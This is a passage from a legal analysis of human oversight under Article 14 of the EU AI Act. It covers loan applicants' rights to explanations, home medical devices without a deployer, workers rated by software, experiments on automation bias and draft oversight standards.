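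For ordinary consumer loans, though not mortgages, national rules based on the EU's 2023 consumer credit directive also entitle a borrower to an explanation and a review whenever the assessment of her creditworthiness involves automated processing, even if a loan officer took part. These rules were due to apply from 20 November 2026. Where they apply, Article 86 of the AI Act adds little, because its third paragraph excludes cases where other EU law already provides an equivalent right.

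### What counts as an explanation

The leading case on explanations is *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22). A mobile phone operator refused a customer a contract costing about €10 a month because an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found her creditworthiness insufficient. The Austrian data protection authority ordered Dun & Bradstreet Austria to give her meaningful information about the logic involved, and the dispute over how much it had to disclose reached the Court of Justice.

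In February 2025, the Court held that she was entitled to a concise and intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles *actually applied* to her data to reach the result. Neither a mathematical formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell her to what extent different data would have changed the result.

If the company believed the information contained trade secrets, it had to give the information to the authority or court, which would weigh the competing interests. National law could not automatically rule out access in such cases.

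XAI researchers call the Court's suggestion a counterfactual explanation, which can mislead a borrower whose circumstances change. On the sample card by Günther and colleagues for a refused applicant, the advice on saving works only if she doesn't also open a checking account, a condition she could hardly have guessed. According to the card, the tool also refuses similar applicants under age 26.5 for the same reason. That doesn't prove age discrimination, but it gives her a specific question to put to the bank or a lawyer.

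Article 22 still has its original wording. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed rewriting it as a list of cases in which automated decisions are lawful, and stating that such a decision can be necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it. The first compromise draft in the Council, where national governments negotiate EU laws, appeared to drop the structural changes, according to *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) by the digital rights network EDRi.

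The governments agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). Parliament had not yet adopted its own position, according to The Paypers' *EU Council backs GDPR change on AI data use* (2026), and the Council and Parliament must still agree on a final text.

Requests for information under Article 15 of the GDPR may become easier to refuse. Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026) reports that the Council would let organisations treat a request as excessive if they can show an "abusive intention", for example when someone sends a flood of near-identical requests only to cause harm. This should not affect an applicant who asks once. It could matter more for organised campaigns, since groups also use these requests to gather evidence. Turki's *Geplante Änderungen der DSGVO* (2026) mentions that Uber drivers have done so to defend their rights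 as workers.

### How the overseer's understanding reaches the applicant

The bank can explain a decision only if someone there understands it. Suppose the applicant with the 0.18 score asks why the bank refused her. The officer could reply that about 18 in 100 people with that score default, that the bank normally refuses anyone above 15 in 100, and that her short time in the job and her existing debts raised the estimate. The officer could add, "I checked your file and found no reason to depart from the score."

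The figures and factors in that letter depend on what the software company must supply under Articles 13 and 14. Günther and colleagues suggest that explanation cards supplied under Article 13 could be an "input from which the deployer builds the explanation to the end user", where "end user" means the affected person. If the software company refused to reveal which factors mattered, the officer would struggle to interpret the score and the bank to explain it.

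Only the last sentence of the letter describes the officer's own conduct. Article 86 requires the bank to explain the tool's role, so if she had approved the refusal without opening the file, the bank would have to disclose that the score decided the matter. The applicant could then use the letter to argue, under *SCHUFA*, that the decision was automated.

### Whether separate rights exclude her from Article 14

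The separate rights support the view that Article 14 does not entitle affected people to interpret a system's output. Article 86 names "any affected person", describes what that person receives and requires the deployer to provide it. It excludes critical infrastructure, covers only significant decisions and allows exceptions in national law. These limits would make little sense if Article 14 already gave affected people a right to interpret the output, because Article 14 applies to every high-risk system without them. The Act would then deny a person an explanation under Article 86 while Article 14 required the provider to equip that same person to interpret the output.

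A defender of the wider reading could reply that the separate rights come too late and exclude some people. An explanation comes only after the decision. A patient whose hospital uses an AI diagnostic device may have no right to notice or an explanation under the Act, because such devices usually become high-risk through Annex I, and Articles 26(11) and 86 cover only Annex III. Article 14 covers systems under both annexes and applies from the design stage, before anyone is harmed.

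These gaps don't show that Article 14 fills them. Legislators left that patient out of Article 86, so they are unlikely to have given her something more demanding in Article 14 without mentioning her. The wider reading wouldn't give her an explanation on request either. The provider would have to design the system suitably, but no provision entitles her to demand that it do so.

The rules on human oversight and the rights of affected people may overlap. EU law often protects the same person twice, and Article 86(3) anticipates overlap with other rights. Designing a system well and explaining a decision later are different tasks, so the Act could in principle have required both for the applicant's benefit. Her separate rights therefore only make it less likely that she is an overseer. The wording that links overseers to an assignment by the deployer is stronger evidence against it.

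### Relying on a breach of Article 14

The applicant doesn't have to be an overseer to complain that oversight is defective. Under Article 85, any person or company with grounds to suspect a breach of the Act may complain to the market surveillance authority, the national body that polices products on sale. For a bank's lending tool, this will normally be the financial supervisor. The authority must take the complaint into account, but the Act doesn't entitle her to a decision. The GDPR gives her more, because a data protection authority must tell her about the progress or outcome of her complaint within three months, and she can go to court if it doesn't.

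A complaint about Article 14 would not give the applicant her loan, but it could have serious consequences for the software company once the article applies. If the market surveillance authority has sufficient reason to think that the tool endangers fundamental rights, Article 79 requires it to check the tool against the whole Act. If the tool fails, the authority must order the company to correct, withdraw or recall it within at most 15 working days. National bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality bodies, can help by obtaining documents. Under the 2026 amendments by the European Parliament and Council, they request the documents through the market surveillance authority, which should respond without undue delay.

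The law is unsettled on whether she could sue the software company for breaching Article 14. The article is part of a regulation, so national courts can apply it directly, and its stated purpose includes protecting fundamental rights such as hers. The Court of Justice has allowed private claims under other EU product rules. In *Muñoz* (2002), it held that a grape trader could bring civil proceedings to make a competitor comply with EU quality standards. In *Mercedes-Benz Group* (2023), it held that rules against devices that weaken emissions controls also protect individual car buyers, who must be able to claim compensation.

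But Article 14 is vaguer than a quality standard for grapes, since it requires oversight to be "effective" and measures to be proportionate. The remedies the Act gives individuals do not include a claim for damages. The applicant would probably have to rely on national law, such as the German rule that allows damages for breach of a statute meant to protect the claimant. She would also have to show that a better screen would have led the officer to lend, which is hard when the officer might have refused her anyway. This would be easier to show if the tool had used the wrong salary and had not shown the officer its inputs.

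The Commission's 2022 proposal for an AI liability directive would have helped claimants prove causation. If a claimant proved that a provider had failed to design a high-risk system for effective oversight under Article 14, a court could have presumed, under certain conditions, that this failure caused the harmful output. Anyone harmed could have used the rule, whether or not they oversaw the system. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025.

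Article 110 adds the Act to the EU directive on representative actions, which lets approved consumer organisations sue businesses on behalf of consumers. Such an organisation could ask a court to stop a practice that breaches the Act, and would not have to prove that any particular borrower was refused a loan because of it. A rejected job applicant might not benefit, because the directive protects consumers.

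If the bank chose an unsuitable overseer, the provision to rely on is Article 26(2), not Article 14. A bank that assigned an untrained officer, or one with no power to override the score, would breach Article 26(2) even if the software company had designed the tool perfectly. That breach could also support a GDPR claim against the bank, because an officer's involvement is poor evidence that a person made the decision if the officer could not override the score.

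## Systems used by private individuals or by the people they affect

When a bank uses AI software to assess a loan applicant, Article 26(2) requires the bank to choose a suitable overseer. A patient who treats herself at home with an AI medical device may have no organisation between her and the company that made it. She operates the device alone, and its results concern her own body. A worker whose software both guides and rates her work does have an employer, but she too uses the system and is subject to it. The wider reading of Article 14 is strongest in these cases.

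### High-risk products in the home

In its draft classification guidelines of May 2026, the European Commission states that household products can be high-risk on the same conditions as professional ones, though most smart appliances won't be. A thermostat that learns a family's routine is not a safety component if its mistakes lead only to a cold room or a higher bill, but one with a safety function could be. Toys with AI safety components can also be high-risk, and young children can't be expected to oversee them.

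Article 14 doesn't cover the most familiar private overseer, a driver watching a lane-assistance system. Vehicle law is in Section B of Annex I, and Article 14 isn't among the few articles of the Act that the Commission's draft lists as applying to Section B products.

Medical devices are in Section A, so they are a better test. Suppose a woman with diabetes buys an app that estimates the carbohydrate in a meal from a photograph and recommends an insulin dose. (The numbers are invented.) She needs one unit for every 10 grams of carbohydrate, and one unit lowers her blood glucose by 2 mmol/L. Her glucose is 10, her target is 6, and the meal contains 60 grams:

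60 / 10 + (10 − 6) / 2 = 8 units

If the app mistakes the 60 grams for 80, it recommends 10 units. The two extra units would take her 4 mmol/L below her target, to about 2, which is dangerously low.

Unlike the refused loan applicant, she could exercise most of the abilities in Article 14(4). If the app displays its estimate of 80 grams, she can compare it with her plate. She can ignore the recommendation, take a smaller dose or delete the app. She is weakest on monitoring, because she can learn little from her own meals about whether the app overestimates rice for everybody. She may also be asleep while a pump doses her automatically, or too low on glucose to think clearly, and so lack what Sterz and colleagues call self-control when she most needs it.

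### Why a private user is not a deployer

Article 3(4) leaves private users out of the definition of deployer, yet Article 2(10) exempts from the Act's obligations "deployers" who are natural persons using AI for purely personal purposes. Read literally, the two provisions are inconsistent, because the exemption covers people who aren't deployers.

The definition is a better guide than Article 2(10) to whether Article 14(4) covers the app. The European Commission's *Recital 13* page repeats the definition's exception for personal use, and Article 2(10) is probably there only to remove doubt. Someone could still use the mismatch between the two to argue that the patient is a deployer without duties, so the app's maker supplied it "to the deployer" and Article 14(4) applies. But an exemption that frees private people from duties is a poor reason to give the maker extra ones.

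On either view, the patient has no duty of oversight and could legally accept every dose without checking it. Wojdyło concludes in *In Principle* that people using high-risk systems privately need not ensure human oversight, while a business using the same system must. The maker's duty under Article 14(1) does not depend on the patient, because the maker must comply before it sells the app.

However, many devices used at home do have a deployer. Taylor Wessing's *When is a medical device including AI subject to the AI Act?* excludes patients from the definition of a deployer but includes hospitals and health authorities that give patients access to a device. The same app can therefore fall under different rules depending on how the patient got it.

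| Arrangement | Likely deployer | Who could oversee the device |
|---|---|---|
| The patient buys the app and nobody else sees her readings | None | The patient, if anyone |
| A hospital supplies it and follows her readings | The hospital | A nurse, perhaps with the patient checking each dose |
| A paid carer from an agency uses it on her | The agency | The carer or her supervisor |
| Her daughter uses it on her, unpaid | None | The daughter, if anyone |

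Article 26(2) might allow the hospital to assign part of the oversight to the patient, by training her and giving her a number to call. She already has authority over what enters her body, and no bank could give a loan applicant that much authority over a loan. The hospital would still need a nurse to look for patterns that a patient can't see. In the last row, the daughter uses the system and her mother is the person affected, so treating "the end user" as overseer would give the role to the daughter.

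### Who oversees a device without a deployer

On one reading, the private user is the overseer, because Article 14(1) doesn't require anyone to have appointed the "natural persons" who oversee a system. With an app bought over the counter, the patient is often the only person who can see a dose before it takes effect. The term certainly covers her, as the European Commission counts consumers as natural persons in its draft guidance on Annex III, although it is discussing people whom systems evaluate.

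However, every more specific provision refers to someone who has been assigned the role. Nobody has assigned the patient anything, and nobody has to check that she is competent or trained. Makers might also use the title of overseer against her, blaming her for an overdose because she failed to notice 20 extra grams. But the law can require a maker to give her the means of oversight without requiring her to use them, just as a car maker must fit a seat belt whether or not the passenger buckles it, so this objection is weaker than it looks.

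Another answer is that the provider would have to build every oversight measure into the product, because without a deployer to carry out measures under Article 14(3)(b), only point (a) remains. The app might cap the dose it recommends, show the carbohydrate estimate beside the recommendation, and ask for confirmation when a dose is far above the patient's usual one.

Point (a) applies only "when technically feasible". If a necessary safeguard could not be built in, there would be no deployer to implement it instead. Article 14(3) still requires measures to match the risks, so the stricter conclusion is that the provider may not sell the product for unsupervised home use.

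Building measures into the system also leaves open who oversees it. A maximum dose works without anyone watching, and Baum and Laux would regard a limit that nobody can revisit as part of the design. The confirmation step does involve a person, the patient. The maker's staff could instead monitor readings remotely. If the maker offered this as a service, it would probably be using the system under its own authority, which would also make it a deployer with a duty to appoint overseers.

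The remaining answer is that the Act leaves a gap. Article 14(4) describes only systems supplied to a deployer. If it covers everything paragraph 1 requires, then paragraph 1 requires nothing for a device that has no deployer. In *The Bidirectional Relationship Between XAI and Regulation*, Hummel, Stenberg and colleagues (2026) argue more generally that the Act regulates relations between organisations and underrepresents end users. They treat the requirement that humans can oversee a system as one of the Act's few references to end users.

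One study adopts a classification of the people around an AI system as users, developers, affected parties, deployers and regulators. The study's own system predicts how long intensive-care patients will stay, so that coordinators can decide whom to move when beds run out. Its end users are clinicians, who work in a hospital that can act as the deployer. A patient using an app is both a user and an affected party, and there is no deployer.

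A complete gap in oversight is hard to reconcile with the rest of the law. Article 14(1) applies to high-risk systems without an exception for consumer products, and the Commission's draft expressly keeps such products in the class. It would be strange to include them but give one of the main requirements no effect. Paragraph 4 is a good reason to limit overseers to appointed people when somebody can appoint them, but applying that limit when nobody can would defeat paragraph 1, which paragraph 4 is supposed to implement.

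The most defensible reading combines parts of all three answers. The provider must design the device so that the private user can oversee it as far as a lay person can, and must build in protection for when she can't. The list in Article 14(4) is a sensible guide to what she needs, though it doesn't apply to her directly. Organisational safeguards are missing, because nobody has to train her, support her or suspend the device when it starts to go wrong. No court or authority appears to have adopted this reading.

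### The official guidance on medical devices

The closest thing to official guidance is MDCG (2025), a set of questions and answers on how the AI Act and the EU's medical device regulations fit together. The Medical Device Coordination Group, made up of member states' representatives, published it in June 2025, and the Artificial Intelligence Board, a similar group for the AI Act, endorsed it. The document is not binding and doesn't represent the Commission's official position.

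According to MDCG, the outside assessment that makes a product high-risk applies to devices in classes IIa, IIb and III, and a few in class I. The medical device regulations define a "user" as any healthcare professional or lay person who uses a device, and MDCG warns that "deployer" does not mean this user. A manufacturer therefore can't simply replace "deployer" with "patient" in Article 14(4).

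MDCG's answers on oversight focus on professionals. Mechanisms and instructions should allow "appropriate supervision by healthcare professionals and institutions", and the only worked example is a surgical robot. None of the answers covers a patient alone at home.

Even so, some of the guidance carries over. MDCG treats oversight as part of risk management and puts safe design first, protective measures such as alarms second, and information for safety last. A manufacturer that relied on a warning in the app's manual would be starting with the lowest priority. MDCG also warns that a highly autonomous surgical robot should not allow human intervention at critical moments if that would leave the patient at risk. Similarly, a patient who stopped an insulin pump completely could come to harm, so a home pump's stop button might have to switch it to a fixed background dose.

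In one passage, MDCG goes further towards the wider reading. It writes that the requirements on human oversight and transparency reinforce the need to give "deployers and affected persons" enough information to understand a system's capabilities, limitations and risks. This is close to Article 14(4)(a) but adds affected persons. However, the passage concerns informing patients and protecting their autonomy. It doesn't give them the power to intervene, and it cites no wording in Article 14 that extends to them.

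The medical device regulation gives private users protections that Article 14 does not clearly give them. Section 22 of its Annex I requires devices for lay persons to suit their skills and means. Where appropriate, such a device must let the lay person verify that it will work as intended, and warn her if it has failed to give a valid result. These checks give her a modest form of oversight that no one has to assign. They are aimed at malfunction, so they might not catch an app that works normally but mistakes 60 grams for 80. Ebers (2024), in *AI Robotics in Healthcare*, discussed other gaps between the two laws in protecting patients and care recipients, focusing mainly on social robots in therapy.

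Article 14 may not continue to govern this question for medical devices. In December 2025 the Commission proposed moving them from Section A to Section B of Annex I. According to Osborne Clarke, the Act would then have applied to them only to a limited extent. The patient, like the driver, would have been outside Article 14. The amendments adopted in 2026 went less far, limiting requirements that overlap with device law. Mondaq's *Life Sciences Outlook 2026* gives 2 August 2027 as the Commission's deadline for specifying them.

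The proposal to reform device law is still going through the legislature. Parliament's health committee adopted its position on 3 December 2026, as Calea Europeană's *PE sprijină stimularea inovării și dezvoltarea de noi dispozitive medicale* reported. The committee wants the Commission to write tailored rules for AI devices, and it wants medical institutions to have rules on human oversight of high-risk devices. A patient who bought her own app would still have no institution to apply those oversight rules.

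### Workers whom the system also rates

A worker is never a private user in this sense, because her activity is professional. Her employer decides whether and how to use the system, so it is the deployer and can appoint her as an overseer. It is unclear, however, whether she would have the "authority" that Article 26(2) requires.

Annex III includes systems that allocate tasks based on individual behaviour or traits, monitor and evaluate workers' performance, or help decide on promotion and dismissal. As with credit scores, an employer can't avoid Article 14 just by having a manager sign the ratings. DLA Piper's *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI* makes this point about employment tools.

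Suppose the bank's lending tool starts rating loan officers. An officer loses two points for each credit score she overrides beyond five a month, and she needs 80 points for her bonus. If she starts on 92, she can override eleven scores in a month and still get the bonus, but a twelfth would leave her on 78. On paper she has the authority to disregard any score, as Article 14(4)(d) envisages, but if she doubts twelve scores, she has a financial reason to accept one of them.

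The software now produces both credit scores and a rating of her, and her position differs for each. She can oversee the credit scores if the bank stops counting overrides against her, but she is the affected person for her own rating. She may know that her overrides were justified, so she is a valuable source of information, but authority to reverse the rating would let her decide her own bonus. Article 26(2) doesn't require overseers to be independent, so the text does not strictly forbid this. Few employers would give her that authority, though, and somebody without a stake in the result would be a better choice.

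Like a refused borrower, a rated worker can't see patterns across many cases. In Wojdyło's example of a system that decides on pay rises, high-level oversight would check that the system keeps to a defined level of parity, without examining individual decisions. Someone in human resources could do this check, and so could a workers' representative if the employer gave her the figures, the training and the power to have the system suspended.

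The two outputs are harder to separate when software allocates work according to its rating of the worker. A delivery app might offer the best orders to couriers with the highest scores, and lower a courier's score when she declines one. Declining is her only way to disregard the output, and it makes the next output worse for her, so it hardly gives her authority over the system. Being self-employed doesn't make her the deployer either, because the platform sets the terms on which she uses the app. The Commission's draft guidelines count self-employed people as natural persons, so her status doesn't exclude her from the Annex III uses that concern natural persons.

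EU law on platform work addresses this problem more directly than the AI Act. The 2024 directive, which member states had to put into national law by 2 December 2026, requires platforms to have enough people to oversee automated decisions about those who work through them. These overseers must have the competence, training and authority to override such decisions. The directive also protects them from dismissal, discipline or other adverse treatment for doing their job. Article 26(2) of the AI Act uses nearly the same words about competence, training and authority but contains no such protection. A loan officer who lost her bonus over the twelfth override would therefore have to argue that the bank had never really given her authority.

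## How well appointed overseers perform and how compliance can be tested

A loan officer who can override credit scores without losing her bonus may still accept wrong scores and reject correct ones. Article 14(1) requires systems to be designed so that people can oversee them "effectively", so how well real overseers perform bears on whether a provider has complied. Most of the evidence concerns professional users who, like the loan officer, decide individual cases with a tool's advice.

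### Experiments with professionals

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran an experiment on human oversight with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues report it in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (2024). First, 528 members of the public played the part of applicants. They added up numbers for five minutes to simulate doing a job. They then received a small sum, which tripled, and chose how much to pay back, to simulate repaying a loan. The researchers trained models on the results to predict who would do well.

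Each professional then made twelve choices, each between two applicants, and earned money according to how well one of the chosen applicants had done. Of the professionals, 460 decided alone, 474 had advice from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and 477 had advice from a "generic" AI that used both and strongly favoured men.

People using the generic AI had much of the help that Article 14(4) describes. They saw a grade for each of an applicant's characteristics, so they could see how gender affected the total. The researchers also told them that relying on this AI might lead them to discriminate, and they were free to ignore its output. They were still as likely to follow it as the other group was to follow the fair AI.

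Professionals deciding alone tended to choose female applicants. Advice from the fair AI removed that tendency, while advice from the generic AI led them to discriminate against women. The generic AI also led to discrimination against Italians, and the fair AI did not reduce nationality bias.

This happened even though the professionals relied fairly little on the AI. When its total grades clearly favoured one applicant, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Most of them would have earned significantly more by always following either AI. Gaudeul and colleagues call this algorithm aversion, the opposite of automation bias. Overseers can therefore ignore much of a tool's advice and still let its discrimination affect their decisions. Article 14(4)(b) mentions only the danger of over-reliance.

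Adding up numbers is very different from real work, and the banking professionals earned only €4.40 on average. The experiment also tested only people who made the decisions. No participant saw more than twelve pairs of applicants, and the researchers found the bias against women by comparing nearly 17,000 choices. In the bank, the analyst would make that comparison.

Thirteen of the professionals took part in follow-up interviews and workshops. They saw themselves as representing their employer, whose interests came before their own view of fairness. They wanted guidance on when to override the AI, and they lacked feedback on whether their decisions had been right. Loan officers have the same difficulty because a borrower may take years to default. The Commission's summary, EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), recommends giving decision-makers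 data on their performance and possible biases, and continuously monitoring the outcomes of AI-assisted decisions.

Experiments in public administration have been a little more encouraging. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) ran three in the Netherlands, the last with 1,345 civil servants. Participants followed an algorithm's prediction no more than the same prediction from a human expert, so the researchers found no automation bias. In one of the earlier experiments, people followed advice more readily when it matched stereotypes about a group, but the civil servants did not. They took part soon after a scandal in which Dutch authorities had used a discriminatory algorithm to pursue parents over childcare benefits, and the researchers suggest that this had made them more alert. If so, awareness can help, as Article 14(4)(b) assumes, though a warning in a manual would probably raise awareness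 less than a national scandal does.

A more accurate tool may make overseers less careful. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026), a study of recruiting at the job site Jobindex, describes an earlier experiment in which experienced recruiters benefited from lower-quality AI but did worse than inexperienced ones with higher-quality AI. Because of this "falling asleep at the wheel," a software company that improves its scoring tool can't assume the bank's oversight will stay as good.

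Frequent overrides don't prove good oversight either. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026) cites a 2018 field study of 15 service-sector firms, in which managers who made exceptions more often made worse hires on average. The review adds that this doesn't mean less human discretion is better everywhere.

The broadest evidence is a meta-analysis (a statistical summary of many studies) of 106 experiments by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024). People working with AI performed on average 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) report in *Humanwashing* that the losses came in decision tasks, while creative tasks showed gains. The combination did worse than the better of the two when the AI alone outperformed people, and better when it did not.

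The comparison doesn't justify Wilson and colleagues' inference that better models may lead to poorer outcomes. Suppose officers alone judge 70% of applicants correctly, the tool alone 85%, and officers with the tool 80%. Officers using the tool do worse than the tool alone, but better than officers without it. Average accuracy is also a poor measure of whether oversight serves the purpose of Article 14. An officer who slightly lowers the tool's overall accuracy might still catch the few errors that would seriously harm an applicant.

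In a 2022 review of policies on government algorithms, Ben Green argued that human oversight policies rest on "an uninterrogated assumption" that people can oversee algorithms effectively, and that they let agencies adopt flawed systems and avoid accountability. Later experiments give good reason to keep doubting the assumption, but they also suggest that the problem is not uniform. Overseers may trust a tool too little as well as too much, and the result varies with the quality of the tool and the setting.

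### Faults that users and affected people find

Evidence that people outside an organisation find faults its staff miss comes mostly from individual cases. In 2020, Twitter users noticed that the site's automatic photo cropping, which isn't a high-risk use under the Act, seemed to favour white faces over Black ones. The company had tested the software for bias before release and found none, but its new analysis in 2021 found a small tilt towards white faces and a larger one towards women. It largely stopped cropping photos automatically.

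Affected people can also suspect a fault that an investigation doesn't confirm. In 2019, customers complained that Apple's credit card gave husbands much higher limits than their wives. New York's financial regulator examined data on nearly 400,000 applicants and reported in 2021 that it had found no unlawful discrimination. The complaints justified an investigation, but only someone with the lender's data could check them.

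No study appears to have asked staff and affected people to look for faults in the same high-risk system, so it is unclear which group would find more. Research on affected people often measures something other than their ability to find faults. *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* (2026), for example, is a conjoint experiment, in which participants choose between options that differ in several features at once. This can show which hiring procedures people prefer, but not whether they could find a mistake in one.

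The experiments on professionals test how people make individual decisions, not how analysts look for patterns over months. They don't show that appointed staff oversee well enough to satisfy Article 14. They also don't support the wider reading, since poor results from loan officers aren't evidence that applicants would do better.

### Proving automation bias in a single decision

Suppose a bank tests 200 loan officers on the same file, in which the applicant's salary is a year out of date. (The numbers are invented.) Half of the officers see the tool's score and half don't. Of the 100 without the score, 70 notice the wrong salary, but only 45 of the 100 with it do. A gap that large is very unlikely to be chance, so the bank can be confident that the score makes its officers less likely to catch the error.

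The bank still can't tell which officers the score misled. Of the 55 who saw it and missed the mistake, about 30 would have missed it anyway. If the score never helped anyone notice the mistake, the chance that it caused a particular officer to miss it is 25/55, or about 45%. A court considering one refusal would know even less, because it would have no comparison group.

Laux and Ruschemeier also conclude that a single decision will rarely prove automation bias, and think that re-enacting a bank's process as an experiment would usually cost too much. They expect the parties to rely on expert witnesses, who would review the conditions in which overseers worked. An expert could check the manual's guidance on over-reliance, or use time stamps to measure how long officers spent on each file. Forty approvals in ten minutes would be strong evidence of inattention, though not of a wrong decision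 in any one case. Bias also implies that the overseer missed a correct answer, and in cases like the hiring tool with unequal selection rates, people can reasonably disagree about what that answer was.

The problem is more serious for a refused applicant than for an authority, because she has to connect the bias to her own refusal. An authority enforcing Article 14(4)(b) only has to show that the software company failed to enable officers to stay aware of the bias. Laux and Ruschemeier fear that companies will treat this as a duty to include a warning. They argue that because oversight has to be effective, the warning must work, and that an authority should check whether it made officers more aware.

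### What the provider and the deployer control

No one party controls all the causes of automation bias. The software company designs the screen and writes the instructions. The bank decides how many files an officer handles, how much training she gets and whether she answers for her mistakes. Her tiredness and conscientiousness matter too. But the Act mentions automation bias only in Article 14, whose duties fall on the provider. Laux and Ruschemeier call this division of duties "asymmetric" in a later version of their article.

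They suggest reading Article 26(2) together with Article 14. The training and support that deployers must give overseers would then include help in resisting automation bias, as far as the deployer controls its causes. A bank that gave each officer three minutes per file could be in breach even if the tool's interface was excellent. The text allows this reading but doesn't clearly require it.

The division may also encourage poor design. The Act names only one bias, over-reliance, so a provider has a reason to push overseers towards rejecting outputs. The software company could put a red banner on every score saying that it might be wrong. If officers then ignored sound scores, the bank would make worse loans and some applicants would be refused without justification, but the company would bear little of the harm. The Joint Research Centre's results make this a realistic worry. Laux and Ruschemeier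 want the European standards to refer to the current state of research, so that companies would have to keep up with findings on both kinds of error.

### Checklists and experiments

A test of compliance might resemble the experiments above. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, by Markus Langer, Veronika Lazar and Kevin Baum, compares two approaches. With a checklist, an auditor would ask whether the system has a stop button, whether the overseers have had adequate training and whether someone has told them about automation bias. With an experiment, overseers would work with the system for a set time while researchers recorded whether they noticed bad outputs, intervened when necessary and overrode the outputs they should have.

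A checklist is easy to use, but a bank could tick every item while its officers approved whatever the tool suggested. The professionals who used the generic AI had a warning, an explanation of each grade and complete freedom to disagree. Their arrangement would have done well on a checklist, yet the discrimination still affected their decisions.

Experiments measure the result that matters under the law, but they are expensive and need people trained in psychology or a similar field. Findings from one setting may not hold in another. It is also unclear how often a company should repeat a test, for instance whether a software update or a change of staff calls for a new one. Langer, Lazar and Baum suggest combining checklists with experiments, running an experiment where the checklist gives no clear answer. They warn that without testable standards, almost any arrangement could pass as compliant,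 especially if the company may explain afterwards why it was the best option. Small businesses without a compliance department would find the uncertainty hardest to handle.

The details of an experiment can determine its result. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* recommends comparing people working alone, people with an AI prediction and people with a prediction plus its reasons, and recording decision times, correction rates and how serious the errors are. A test of the bank's tool would need to include sound scores as well as wrong ones. If 8 of 40 files contained a wrong score, an officer who overrode all 40 would catch every error but also reject 32 sound scores.

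Article 14 sets no pass mark, even for a well-designed experiment. If officers caught six of the eight errors and overrode two sound scores, the authority would still have to decide whether their oversight was "effective". One possible benchmark is how well the same officers do without the tool, but a bank might fairly object that oversight should reduce the tool's risks, not match the results of lending without it.

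### Who must be in the test

The dispute over who the overseers are becomes a practical one here, because a test is only as good as its sample.

| Overseer | Whom the provider would test | A suitable task |
|---|---|---|
| The deployer's decision-maker | Trained loan officers with the tool and its manual | Find the wrong scores without overriding sound ones |
| The deployer's monitor | Analysts with several months of figures | Notice that a data supplier has begun to send last year's salaries |
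| An affected person, on the wider reading | Loan applicants, including some who find official letters difficult | Interpret their own score; they have no means of overriding it |
| A private user with no deployer | People with diabetes using a dosing app at home | Notice that the app has mistaken 60 grams of carbohydrate for 80 |

On the usual reading, the software company can leave applicants out of its tests, and their failure to understand a chart meant for officers would not be a breach. On the wider reading, testing only officers would miss most of the people the design must serve. The company would have to recruit from the general public, whose knowledge varies far more than that of trained staff, so it would need a larger sample. It would also have to give applicants some power over the tool before it could test how well they used that power. The Joint Research Centre recruited 528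 applicants for its experiment, but only to produce results for the professionals to judge.

The software company must also choose officers for its tests who resemble its customers' staff. Experienced lenders at a large bank may do well with a display that confuses a new employee at a small one. Testing rested volunteers in a quiet room would show what people can do with the design, but not what happens under the bank's workload. Only the bank can test that, and no provision expressly requires it to.

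### Who will settle the meaning

The most detailed answer will probably come from a European standard on human oversight, prEN 18229-3. DIN, the German standards body, published the German edition of the draft, *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), on 7 August 2026 and took comments until 7 October. The standard was not yet final in early December.

The draft's headings fit the usual reading. Those on help with interpreting outputs, training material and the means of intervening refer to "designated persons", and another covers the review of "oversight assignments". Like "assigned" in Article 14(4), "designated" suits a loan officer much better than a refused applicant or a private user with no deployer. Other headings in the DIN edition cover retrospective review, intervention after an alert and continuous monitoring, which could include the work of both the officer and the analyst. The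 draft also has separate clauses on awareness of automation bias and on testing for it, so a warning alone may not be enough.

According to BSI's *BS EN 18229-3 AI trustworthiness framework*, the British entry for the same draft, the document is mainly for organisations that put AI systems on the market or into service. It will therefore probably do little about the causes of automation bias that lie with deployers.

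Once the Commission publishes a reference to a standard in the EU's Official Journal, authorities must presume that a provider who follows it meets the requirements it covers, unless they can show otherwise. The Commission has so far cited one standard under the Act, EN 18286, which Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026) describes as covering quality management under Article 17. That standard went out for comment in late 2025 and, according to Digital Policy Alert, became applicable on 14 October 2026. At the same pace, the oversight standard would be ready in the second half of 2027, shortly before Article 14 starts to apply to the bank's tool. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) points out that the new dates are fixed regardless of the standards, so a late standard would not delay the duty.

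People who dislike the term "designated persons" may struggle to change it in time. To speed up the work, the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC (2025) decided that if responses to a draft are positive, they will skip the formal vote and hold any comments for the next version. In November 2026, the EU's Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to make the process more open (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

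The Commission's guidance is also unfinished. MLex's *EU Commission splits AI Act's guidelines on high-risk systems* reported that the Commission would separate its guidance on which systems are high-risk from its guidance on how the obligations apply to different parties. The second set could specify who the overseers are. The Commission planned it for 2026, according to EOC's *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*, but does not appear to have published it by early December.

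A smaller document, the template for fundamental rights assessments under Article 27, may influence banks sooner. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the Commission is taking comments on it until 15 January 2027. A bank will have to send its assessment results to the market surveillance authority, so the authority will have the bank's own account of its oversight measures before any complaint arrives.

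National market surveillance authorities will enforce Article 14 against most high-risk systems. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains that the Commission's AI Office handles some others, such as systems built on a general-purpose model from the same company. In early 2026, several member states had not yet named their authorities, according to Digital Watch's *Commission delays high risk AI guidance*.

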